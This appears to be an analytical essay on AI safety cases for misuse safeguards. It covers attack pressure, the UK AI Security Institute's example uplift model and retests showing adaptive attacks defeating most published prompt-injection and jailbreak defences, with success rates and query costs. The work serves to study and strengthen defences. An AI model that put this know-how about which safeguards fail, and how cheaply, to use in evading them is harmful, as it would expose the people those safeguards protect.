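# The assumption of weakening attackers in AI safety cases

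## What a robustness claim assumes about future attackers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear plant operators and aircraft makers write them, and AI developers and governments have taken an interest in them for the most capable AI models. A pharmacist who wants to sell strong painkillers might write a small one for the inspector. It would explain what the shop will sell and to whom, what could go wrong, and why a locked cabinet and a prescription check keep the risk low, with a year of sales records as evidence.

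*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough. It divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Its sample objective for an AI model is an annual risk below one in ten million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds.

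A safeguard is any measure that stops a capable model from helping with harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), ban accounts and check identities. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. In the pharmacy, the prescription check is a safeguard, a forged prescription is like a jailbreak, and a stolen pad of blank prescriptions, which works for any drug, is like a universal jailbreak.

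A red team is a group of people a developer pays or invites to attack a system so that it can measure and fix the system's weaknesses. A pharmacist, for example, might hire actors to present forged prescriptions. A patch is a change that closes a known hole. If one forgery succeeds, the staff might start telephoning the doctor named on each prescription. An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes method in response. A forger who hears about the calls might print an accomplice's number on the next prescription.

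A robustness claim is the claim that an AI system's safeguards will hold up against attackers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives two common definitions of an AI safety case, one concerning a system that is safe enough "to deploy in a given way" and the other a system deployed "to a particular setting". Attackers are part of the setting. The evidence for a robustness claim comes from past attacks, but theSAFETY case covers a future deployment, so the claim needs some premise about who will attack next year and how well. People who want forbidden help from a model can read about its safeguards and try something else, whereas metal fatigue in an aircraft wing proceeds at the same pace whatever engineers have written about it.

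Authors often leave that premise out, and their argument then holds only if attackers stay at the same strength or weaken. "The assumption of weakening attackers" is an interpretation of published arguments, not an established doctrine. Several authors whose arguments seem to need the assumption also contradict parts of it in print.

### Attack pressure

"Attackers get stronger" can mean that there are more attackers, that each spends more hours attacking, or that an hour of attack achieves more. Attack pressure is the product of these three quantities.

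Suppose 100 people each spend 10 hours a month attacking a model, and it takes 1,000 hours of attack on average to find one working jailbreak. Together they find an average of one jailbreak a month. If the model then becomes popular and 400 people attack it, with the same skill and for the same 10 hours each, they find an average of four a month. This increase happens even though each attacker is still the sort of person the developer planned for.

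Because the factors multiply, modest changes compound. If twice as many people each spend 50% more hours and get twice the yield per hour, the pressure is six times as great. The factors can also move in opposite directions. If half the attackers give up but a better tool makes each remaining hour four times as productive, the pressure still doubles.

There is some evidence that each factor can change. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, expect many more people to look for vulnerabilities once a model is public. Many of them mean no harm, but they may share the jailbreaks they find, and everyone who copies one achieves more per hour of effort. Training can also add attackers. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, but the account is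 second-hand and doesn't indicate how many members learn to do it well.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that attackers with ten tries at a prompt injection (an input designed to get around a model's safeguards) succeed about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would have about a 7 percent chance of success, and the same attacker would reach 75 percent after twenty tries and 97 percent after fifty. Real tries resemble one another, so the chance of success probably rises more slowly than this, but it still rises with more tries.

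Attackers can get more from the same effort without new techniques, by choosing better combinations of known ones. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests safeguards, built a pool of known jailbreak techniques and combined them at random. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 of 1,000 random combinations (6 percent) produced a universal jailbreak against xAI's Grok 4.5 model, meaning one that succeeded more than 75 percent of the time in at least one area of harm. When experts chose the combinations from the same pool, 385 of 500 (77 percent) produced one.

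### Three beliefs that are easy to confuse

A robustness claim may assume that attackers will keep the skills and methods they have today. It may assume that they will lose interest, so that fewer of them try or each tries for less time. Or it may assume that vulnerabilities will run out as developers patch them, so that even a motivated and skilled attacker finds fewer per hour. These assumptions are independent, and different evidence would refute each one. People tend to rely on them without writing them down.

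A robustness claim that assumes attackers will stay as they are usually does so because it relies on a fixed set of attack prompts. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* lists runs on existing datasets among the acceptable kinds of evidence. Such a dataset reflects what attackers knew when it was compiled. Timm and colleagues rewrote public jailbreaks before using them because developers patch the exact wording of widely shared prompts, while the underlying trick often still works in new words. A developer that reran last year's prompts would therefore see its score improve even if real attackers had kept pace.

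FAR.AI's own test also used a fixed, though very large, set of attacks. In July 2026, it found no universal jailbreak for either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that this "does not guarantee security", and they excluded every method that adjusts an attack based on the target's responses. Their result is good evidence about common attacks of mid-2026, but not much evidence about adaptive attackers.

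**Attackers lose interest.** This assumption usually enters a safety case through a test result that has a date but no expiry date. In the earlier example, 100 people together spend 1,000 hours a month looking for jailbreaks. A red team that works for 1,000 hours and finds no universal jailbreak has matched the public's first month of effort, but after a year the public has spent 12,000 hours. Anyone who quotes the red team's result in month twelve as if it were still relevant is assuming that most of those people stopped in month two.

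The assumption that attackers will weaken is easy to confuse with a similar but respectable argument. Clymer and colleagues ask how long a novice is willing to spend on an attempt to cause large-scale harm, and count on some novices to give up if safeguards push the time required beyond that. Their argument depends on the evasion cost, which is the time or money an attacker must spend to get forbidden help past the safeguards. This claim about one person's patience within one attempt is plausible, but it could hold even if twice as many people started attempts next year.

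An attacker who gives up on one model may also have switched to another, which is called displacement. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of its tests, puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at under $300 for both Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two more robust models, FAR.AI found none below an estimated $14,000. Given this gap, a month with few attacks on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models could mean that attackers were targeting other companies' models.

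A robustness claim may assume that attackers will run out of vulnerabilities to find. This assumption is usually left implicit in a count of fixed bugs, which readers take for progress, but Mozilla has stated it openly. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had helped to find. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can at last find them all. An earlier scan with an older model had led to 22 fixes. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) called 271 "an extraordinary number". Without an estimate of how many vulnerabilities remain, the count could be read as progress, because Firefox has 271 fewer than before, or as a sign that the supply was larger than anyone had thought, because a better tool turned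 up about twelve times as many as the last one.

Mozilla has reasons besides the count. Its engineers saw no bug that a top human researcher could not have found, and they point out that Firefox has a modular design that people can reason about. In a footnote, Mozilla concedes that AI-written code could exceed human understanding and contain more complex bugs.

It is harder to make the same case for a language model's safeguards, because the "holes" are prompts and nobody designed the model in modules. FAR.AI's pool has 67 techniques, which combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks. One good patch may disable many of these at once, so that number is weaker evidence than it seems. But Grok's safeguards clearly improved in only one of five areas between versions 4.3 and 4.5. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological harm in the older version and none in the newer one,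 which would look like progress if counted alone, but in the other four areas the newer version had about as many as the older one, or more.

### Two ways to get the same test score

The result of a safeguard test depends on both the safeguards and the people attacking them. If attacks succeed less often, the safeguards may have become stronger or the attackers may be weaker than before.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured this by setting language models to attack other language models in more than 600 pairings. They rated each model by its score on MMLU-Pro, an exam for AI models that covers many subjects, and found that an attack's chance of success followed the gap between the two ratings. Their median curve is

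logit(success) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker) − logit(defender)] − 0.79

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), a way of stretching a score between 0 and 1 over the whole number line.

Suppose, using invented scores, that an attacker and a defender both score 0.5. The gap is zero, and attacks succeed 31 percent of the time. One company improves its model until it scores 0.7, and the same attacker's success rate falls to 9.5 percent. A second company leaves its model at 0.5 and tests it with a weaker attacker that scores 0.3. This attacker also succeeds 9.5 percent of the time, so the two results would look identical in a safety case. Then someone releases a free model that scores 0.7, and real attackers start using it. They succeed 31 percent of the time against the first company's model and 66 percent of the time against the second's.

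Neither company changed anything on the day the free model came out. This is why Panfilov and colleagues want developers to retest deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model appears.

The same curve also gives the best argument that attackers do weaken. If defenders keep improving and an attacker's ability is fixed, the attacker's success must fall, and Panfilov and colleagues forecast this for human red-teamers. The forecast assumes that ability is fixed, so it doesn't apply to a person who attacks with the help of the newest open model. And a developer that tests each new generation of models with the same unaided human team may see its scores improve partly because the team is falling behind.

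Exam scores are only a rough measure of defence, though. Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute reported that capability explains only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resist universal jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Some models went from resisting for ten minutes to resisting for seven hours within six months, which Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, credits to engineering effort. Panfilov and colleagues also found that four early Llama models from Meta resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training. The defender's term in the formula may therefore be unreliable. Even so, robustness still depends on both attacker and defender, and Davies also finds that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve.

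In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call it naive to argue that outsiders will fail to misuse a model because the developer's own staff failed, since a bad actor may try much harder. They would compensate by giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser thresholds. These advantages make up for a known shortfall in effort at the time of the test. How long they remain sufficient depends on how fast outside attackers are improving, which must be estimated separately.

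### Where authors state the assumption, or deny it

Some papers state parts of the assumption explicitly, sometimes to reject them. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says that new ways around safeguards will emerge during deployment and that more people will try them. Shah and colleagues want developers to re-evaluate safeguards periodically because new lines of attack may appear quickly. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research centre GovAI, asks companies to report how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge, and notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work.

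A safety case can acknowledge change without accounting for it in its argument. The sample safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in what users can get out of the model, and the developer must write a new case once the model exceeds that allowance. The sketch sets no such limit for attackers. However, Buhl and colleagues present it only as an illustration, and it relies little on safeguards because it argues that the model is too weak to cause catastrophe. The example by Clymer and colleagues does rely on safeguards. It calls for continuous testing after release, but its risk calculation holds the number of attempts per year fixed. Clymer and colleagues list this among their modelling assumptions, and they warn that some of those assumptions are false but say that all of them "can be made conservative".

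## The UK AI Security Institute's example safety case

Clymer and colleagues, who include staff of the AI Security Institute and of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, published their example in May 2025. It concerns an invented developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, would give real help to someone planning large-scale harm. The developer can't argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous, so it has to argue that its safeguards keep the danger small. That argument needs some account of the people who will try to get past the safeguards.

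### The claims and the evidence under them

The top claim is that the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, which could be measured in deaths per year or money. To support it, the developer argues that the assistant could add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular path to harm, that safeguards and policies keep the risk on that path below the limit, and that the safeguards will stay in place. A novice is someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. Clymer and colleagues mostly leave the path unnamed, though a few lines show they had making pathogens in mind.

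Nearly all the evidence is meant to support the claim that safeguards and policies keep the risk down. For that claim to hold, the developer's tests must give a cautious estimate of the risk one month ahead, and the developer must keep its promise to correct the deployment within a month of seeing the risk move toward the limit. Because the developer keeps making new one-month forecasts, nobody has to predict what attackers will be able to do in a year. The argument can hold even if attackers improve, as long as the tests detect the improvement early enough.

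The forecast is cautious only if the requests in the tests resemble those of a real attacker and the tested safeguards are no stronger than the real ones. The testers must be better at evasion than novices and have at least as much money and information. The model must also behave in the tests as it will in use. Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement for much of this.

Part of that judgement concerns attackers' motives. Clymer and colleagues dismiss the possibility that someone poisoned the training data to make the model misbehave on cue, because nobody who might do so would plausibly want to help novices make pathogens. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research in which as few as 250 malicious documents were enough to plant such behaviour. If so few documents are enough, more people could poison the data, and the argument has to hold for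 the motives of all of them.

### How the red team measures evasion cost

The red team in the example consists of contractors and members of the public in a bounty programme. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that covers the whole path to harm, and keep it from the staff who build the safeguards. Each red-teamer then tries to get the assistant to answer as many of the requests as possible, in any order and any wording. They may use whatever a novice could, including other AI models, social media, black markets and a cash budget. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as good as the unprotected assistant's answer).

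Each red-teamer's results form a curve that plots requests answered against time spent evading safeguards. One red-teamer might get no answers for forty hours, then find a universal jailbreak and get every request answered in an afternoon, while another gets one answer every ten hours. The developer combines the curves and extrapolates beyond the hours tested. Clymer and colleagues consider this extrapolation so difficult that they recommend testing continuously.

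Account bans would constantly interrupt the red team, so the test system only tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long a banned user needs to get past the identity checks again. A real user with a new jailbreak might have only a few useful questions to ask before the daily patch closes it, but a red-teamer could use it on the whole list of requests. The developer in the test therefore patches after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

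Several of these choices deliberately overstate the danger. For example, real attackers need particular answers in a particular order, whereas red-teamers may choose whichever are easiest to get. Clymer and colleagues also set incentives for the contractors, who earn bonuses for evasion, hold no shares in the company and lose their place if they do much worse than their peers.

The argument requires red-teamers to be, on average, individually more competent than novices. But a novice can copy a jailbreak that someone more skilled has shared. Clymer and colleagues account for this after release by letting the red team search the internet for shared jailbreaks and buy them on the dark web. Before release there are few shared jailbreaks to find, so the first estimate mostly leaves out those that the public discovers later.

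### The uplift model

An evasion cost of forty hours might stop some attackers and merely annoy others. To convert hours into expected harm, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model:

U = R(post) − R(none)

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Both integrals run from zero to infinity.

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the number comes from |
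|---|---|---|
| U | Uplift: the yearly harm that the safeguarded assistant adds | The model's output |
| R(none), R(post) | Expected yearly harm with no assistant, and with the safeguarded one | Calculated |
| a | Number of attempts a year | Expert judgement |
| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| t, f_T(t) | Time spent on an attempt, and how common each length of attempt is | Expert judgement |
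| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | Expert judgement |
| p_pre(t) | The same with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
| p_post(t) | The same with the safeguarded assistant | The last equation |
| r | Number of requests the assistant has answered | A running count |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per unit of time to an unprotected assistant | Experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
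| E(r) | Time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | The red team |

The last equation adds the effect of safeguards. A novice who needs r/Q days to make r requests to an unprotected assistant needs r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards in place, and has the same chance of success. Safeguards in this model therefore stop people only by delaying them, so that some give up before they finish.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people a year attempt an attack. Eight give up after one month and two continue for six, for a total of 20 months of work. A successful attack kills 1,000 people. With no assistant, each month of work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success, so the expected toll is 20 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 20 deaths a year. With an unprotected assistant, each month adds 1 percentage point, so the expected toll is 200 deaths a year.

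Without safeguards, a novice could put 30 requests a month to the assistant. The red team finds that safeguards add four days of evasion to each request. (E(r) is really a random quantity, because some people are luckier or more skilled, but this example uses a single figure.) Those 30 requests now take one month of work plus 120 days of evasion, or five months in all. A month of effort therefore adds only 0.2 points, the toll is 40 deaths a year and the uplift is 20. If the developer has set its uplift limit at 30, the assistant passes.

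One text version of the paper has p_pre where the equation for R(none) above has p_none. This looks like a mistake, because Clymer and colleagues define p_none as the chance of success with no assistant and would otherwise never use it. With p_pre, the equation would put the death toll without the assistant in the invented case at 200 and the uplift at minus 160, which would mean that releasing the assistant saved 160 lives a year.

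### Three policies and a sudden jailbreak

The developer commits to three policies. It tests the assistant before release and does not deploy it if the estimated risk is over the limit. It keeps testing while the assistant is in use, and gives red-teamers months to look for new methods. If it predicts from a test that risk will exceed the limit, it corrects the deployment within one month by strengthening the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

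Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case to check whether a one-month response is fast enough. Novices start attempts at random times, and on a chosen date a universal jailbreak turns the safeguarded assistant into an unprotected one. Anyone partway through an attempt keeps their progress and works faster from then on. Averaged over many runs, the yearly risk is level before the jailbreak, then climbs and settles at a higher level. The risk crosses the limit three months after the jailbreak. Since the developer needs only one month to respond, they judge the response time sufficient. They add that if no defence can be found, the developer can still restrict access in time.

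They describe the one-month figure as arbitrary and warn that it would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. The three-month figure also depends on the example's settings, and the invented case above gives an idea of how strongly. With a limit of 30 deaths a year, the same procedure shows uplift crossing the limit about four days after the jailbreak, because month-long attempts that finish that week have already benefited from it. If month-long attempts can never succeed and only six-month attempts count, uplift crosses the limit after about 34 days. A one-month response would be far too slow in the first version and barely quick enough in the second.

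The two periods may also start at different times. The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but as the claims are worded, the developer's month begins only when the developer identifies the rising risk. If a jailbreak stayed secret for ten weeks, the developer would have about three weeks left for a response that takes a month. A footnote counts noticing the problem as part of the month, which is the safer reading but requires a red team that detects the problem quickly.

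### Which assumptions are cautious

Clymer and colleagues say that all of their assumptions "can be made conservative", but this is easier to accept for some assumptions than for others. In the simulation, an attacker who breaks a safeguard gets everything the unprotected assistant could give, which is probably pessimistic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) finds from limited testing that most of the jailbreaks people reported to the company also made the model less capable, sometimes substantially. The simulation also caps the number of useful requests a day, and Clymer and colleagues tell developers to set this cap at an upper bound.

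The example safety case assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unprotected assistant, but spend longer on them. This is less cautious than it looks, since a sensible person would look elsewhere for an answer that takes two weeks to get from the assistant. In the invented case, if evasion took 14 days per request, the formula would give about 13 deaths a year, fewer than the 20 expected with no assistant. This happens because novices in the model keep trying to evade the safeguards even when they would do better without the assistant. A developer could fix this by never letting p_post fall below p_none.

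The example also assumes that every successful attempt lasts at least two weeks. This assumption is cautious only if no shorter attempt can work, and Anthropic admits it is unsure whether a non-expert could get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out alone. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms to future work.

The safety case holds the attackers constant by assuming that a "fixed number of attempts occur per year", "uniformly distributed over time". A developer can be cautious by choosing a high number, but the choice is no longer cautious if the true number rises above it. Uplift is proportional to the number of attempts, a, so 16 attempts a year instead of ten would put the invented case over its limit.

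The AI Security Institute's expectation of more attackers during deployment doesn't strictly contradict this assumption. Most people who look for jailbreaks have no plan to kill anyone, so their number could grow tenfold while the number of serious attempts stayed the same. Their discoveries would show up in E(r), which the red team keeps measuring. But nobody in the example measures a, and none of the three policies includes a way to detect a change in it. Clymer and colleagues do say in their conclusion that developers should keep revisiting assumptions and threat models.

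Using the same a with and without the assistant raises a further problem. Clymer and colleagues assume that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. But if the task becomes easier, people who would never have started may try. Suppose ten people a year would make an attempt without the assistant and 15 would with it. In the invented case, deaths with the safeguarded assistant rise to 60, and the uplift is 40 instead of 20. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models a similar effect for actors who want to acquire an AI capability, and finds that as costs fall, steadily more of them have a reason to do so. His framework is stylised and does not count real attackers, but it is hard to dispute that lower costs increase their number.

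The number also depends on other companies, because of the displacement that Timm and colleagues warn about. When a competitor with weak safeguards fixes them, its former abusers have to go somewhere, and a developer could see more attempts in a year when it changed nothing. (The same competitor makes the model's baseline too strict in another way, since R(none) describes a world with no assistant, and a novice who can already use a rival's gains less from this one.)

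The assumption that attempts are independent is a limited problem because the model adds up expected harm, and ten attempts with a 1 percent chance of success each have the same expected total whether they tend to succeed together or separately. The problem arises when one attempt makes the next one easier, for example because someone shares a jailbreak. The developer then needs a higher success curve, but will get one only if the red team has found the same jailbreak.

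For the simulation, Clymer and colleagues also assume: "The released jailbreak does not change the rate or spacing of attempts." This doesn't seem cautious, because news of a working jailbreak might prompt more people to start. The effect on risk depends on how long an attack takes. If it takes six months and the developer responds within one, a person who starts on the day of the jailbreak gets one month of help without safeguards and five months with them. A rush of such people adds some risk, but much less than a rush of people who need only a month.

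Attackers might also time their attempts. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 blog post, models an attacker who can use a jailbreak now or save it for a more capable model. At the current pace of improvement, the attacker can gain more by waiting months or even years, provided jailbreaks stay usable for long enough. Attempts would then cluster after the release of a strong model, and the attacks seen before the release would make the safeguards look better than they were. I would not give this argument much weight for the novices in the example, who have little money and face daily patches that make a saved jailbreak likely to stop working.

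### The Institute's Principles and later arguments

The example follows guidance that the Institute published in February 2025, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which comes with a template for developers to fill in. In the Institute's summary, a developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments and then decides whether the evidence and the plan together are good enough. The requirements should name the attackers the developer has in mind and any assumptions it makes. The list should include "maintenance safeguards", which are meant to keep the other safeguards effective over time.

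Clymer and colleagues do well by this standard because they write down their assumptions about attackers and plan for maintenance through daily patching, the jailbreak bounty and continuous testing. The Institute also wants developers to justify their belief that their safeguards will keep meeting the requirements, and it cites new jailbreaks as a reason they might not. It does not explain in that summary how to forecast the number or skill of attackers, so a developer could follow all five steps and still assume that these stay constant.

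Continuous testing is difficult in practice. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which offers reusable templates, developers who want to keep a safety case up to date would have to take in and verify a constant stream of evidence and revise the argument whenever the system's behaviour changed. They lack common standards and tools for doing so. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises safety cases in the AI alignment literature for concentrating on the decision to release, or on a "deployment window", and neglecting the rest of a system's life. This criticism applies only partly to the example, which includes testing after release but covers little of how the developer built the model.

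Developers' own published arguments have been looser than the example. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post on safeguards against biological misuse, credits OpenAI and Anthropic with decent evidence of robustness but not with "a full valid safety case". In its February 2026 report, Anthropic, unlike the example, gives no figure for attempts per year. It instead judges the likelihood of several routes an attacker might take, such as using a public jailbreak, finding a private one, buying one, abusing a trusted customer's exemption or stealing the model itself. Anthropic also says it monitors for significant changes in the number of potential attackers, which the example does not measure, but it gives no number that would trigger a response.

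Anthropic had earlier estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This estimate allows for repeated failures of the safeguards, whereas the simulation has only one. In the invented case, safeguards that were down one day in ten would raise the uplift from 20 deaths a year to 36, and one day in five would raise it to 52. Attackers who saved their questions for those days could raise it further. Anthropic reports that it knew of no such public jailbreak in more than six months, so the actual frequency may be far lower than its estimate.

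The argument is weaker for private jailbreaks. Anthropic reasons that extensive red-teaming has found only a limited number of jailbreaks, and that many exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a known one may also block others that nobody has found. This is a mild form of the belief that vulnerabilities run out. Anthropic found no jailbreaks in private forums, but acknowledges that this could mean either that there are none or that it didn't get into the right forums.

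According to the same report, jailbreaks that Anthropic learned of through its bounty programme and outside red-teaming took longer to fix than the company had hoped. Anthropic later disclosed that its classifiers had not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the company's August 2026 risk report. Around 50,000 people had access through these platforms. Outside vendors had vetted them, many with inadequate screening. In the example safety case, the evidence that safeguards will stay in place consists of the developer's own policies and the judgement that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove them. Anthropic's classifiers were off without any outsider removing them, and the gap lasted eleven months, whereas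 Clymer and colleagues allow one month for a correction.

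## Twelve published defences retested against adaptive attackers

Researchers usually test a new defence for language models on a fixed list of attacks that worked against older models, which is a gentler test than the red team in Clymer and colleagues' example would run. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but in the retest, attacks on most of the defences succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

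Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released the study in October 2025, and it is part of the USENIX Security 2026 conference. They kept each defence the same and changed the attacker, but did not follow attackers over time. The study therefore tests the belief that attackers will keep their present methods when they meet a new safeguard.

### What the retest found

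Ten of the twelve defences target prompt injections, which here means instructions that an outsider hides in material an AI agent will read while working for someone else. For example, an agent that pays a company's bills might open an invoice containing an instruction in small print to pay a different account. The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks.

| Kind of defence | How it should work | Attack success in the retest |
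|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions remind the model of its real task or tell it to refuse harmful ones | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching at least 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training | The developer trains the model further on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filtering | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor at least 90%, PIGuard 71% |
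| Secret knowledge | A hidden check reveals whether planted text has changed the model's behaviour | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel failed in every case |

These figures depend heavily on the model each defence is paired with. Nasr and colleagues ran one of their automated attacks on seven of the defences, each paired with four models. The attack succeeded at least 90 percent of the time in 14 of the 28 pairings, and its lowest success rate was 47 percent, against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting. With no defence, it succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75 percent of cases and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them.

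The results for GPT-5 Mini also show how a fixed test can mislead. The benchmark's standard attack never worked on this model, with or without a defence, so a new filter tested against that attack would have scored perfectly even if it did nothing.

Other retests also found that adaptive attacks get past defences, but with lower success rates. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already bypassed eight defences more than half the time in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign on small models, and the adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50 percent of the time.

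### Budgets, people and judges

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power. A safety case like the one Clymer and colleagues describe also requires an estimate of how much effort evasion takes, and the study allows a rough one. Against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the automated search needed a median of 13 queries to find its first success. The median was 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with the PIGuard filter. These medians leave out cases in which the search never succeeded. Even 46 queries is very little work for a program. The filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74 percent to 39 percent.

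The search could use up to 800 queries per case, though it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. A second automated attacker learned by trial and error over 32 sessions of five tries per case. Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition for human attackers, with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 cases that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them. This comparison favours the people because it pools the results of many participants but counts only a single run of the search. Only three participants tried all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search.

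Most individual submissions failed. Nasr and colleagues give separate results for 30 challenges with a defence in place, and fewer than a tenth of submissions worked in 23 of them. A developer who looked only at the average submission would have thought several of these defences strong.

For most of the prompt injections, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's task in a simulated workplace. For jailbreaks, a classifier helped to judge whether the model's answer was harmful. Automated judges make mistakes, and in one test the attacking model learned to earn high scores without succeeding, so Nasr and colleagues checked all the attacks by hand, and human judges ruled on disputed entries in the competition. The researchers kept each original paper's benchmark where they could, so the success rates can't be used to rank the defences against one another.

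### The same fault in image classifiers

Researchers who defend image classifiers had met this problem years earlier. Attackers make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Almost nobody who proposed a defence in 2017 tested it against attacks designed to beat it, but nearly everyone did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them, as they report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

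Almost all thirteen papers had reported adaptive tests, but these often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for their attacks. They sent their results to the people who had designed the defences, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked. A safety case that only reports "adaptive" testing could have the same fault, so a reader needs to know how hard the testers tried and what they changed during testing.

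Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because a person had to tailor each one. Five years later, Nasr and colleagues gave an attacking model the methods section of each paper, and the model did much of the tailoring. This comparison is an imperfect measure of progress because images and text are different targets, but it suggests that a person can now achieve more per hour of effort, which is one of the three factors in attack pressure.

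### How success grows with the number of tries

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much persistence helps an attacker. They wrote 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to manipulate another into breaking a rule, for example by revealing a password. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers all of them. The defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones, like a chatbot when a user opens a new conversation. Three models each played both roles, in a total of 945 contests.

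| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

These are the revised figures. Jain and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract gives a range of 8.3 to 19.0 percent after 15 rounds. The overall success rate was still rising when the contests ended. However, the researchers had adjusted their scenarios so that attacks could emerge over several rounds, which probably makes the first round look safer than it would in a random sample of tasks.

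If every try has the same chance of success p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that an attack with a 1 percent chance of success per try has about a 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries, and a 98 percent chance in 400. Real attackers' success rates can be higher or lower than this calculation predicts.

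Attackers who learn from earlier tries succeed more often than they would if each try were independent. Across the contests that Jain and colleagues ran, 0.3 percent of attacks succeeded in the first round. Fifteen independent rounds at that rate would give a total of about 5 percent, but the actual total was 11 percent. In a separate experiment, attackers who could see their earlier tries won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of tries but no memory of them won none.

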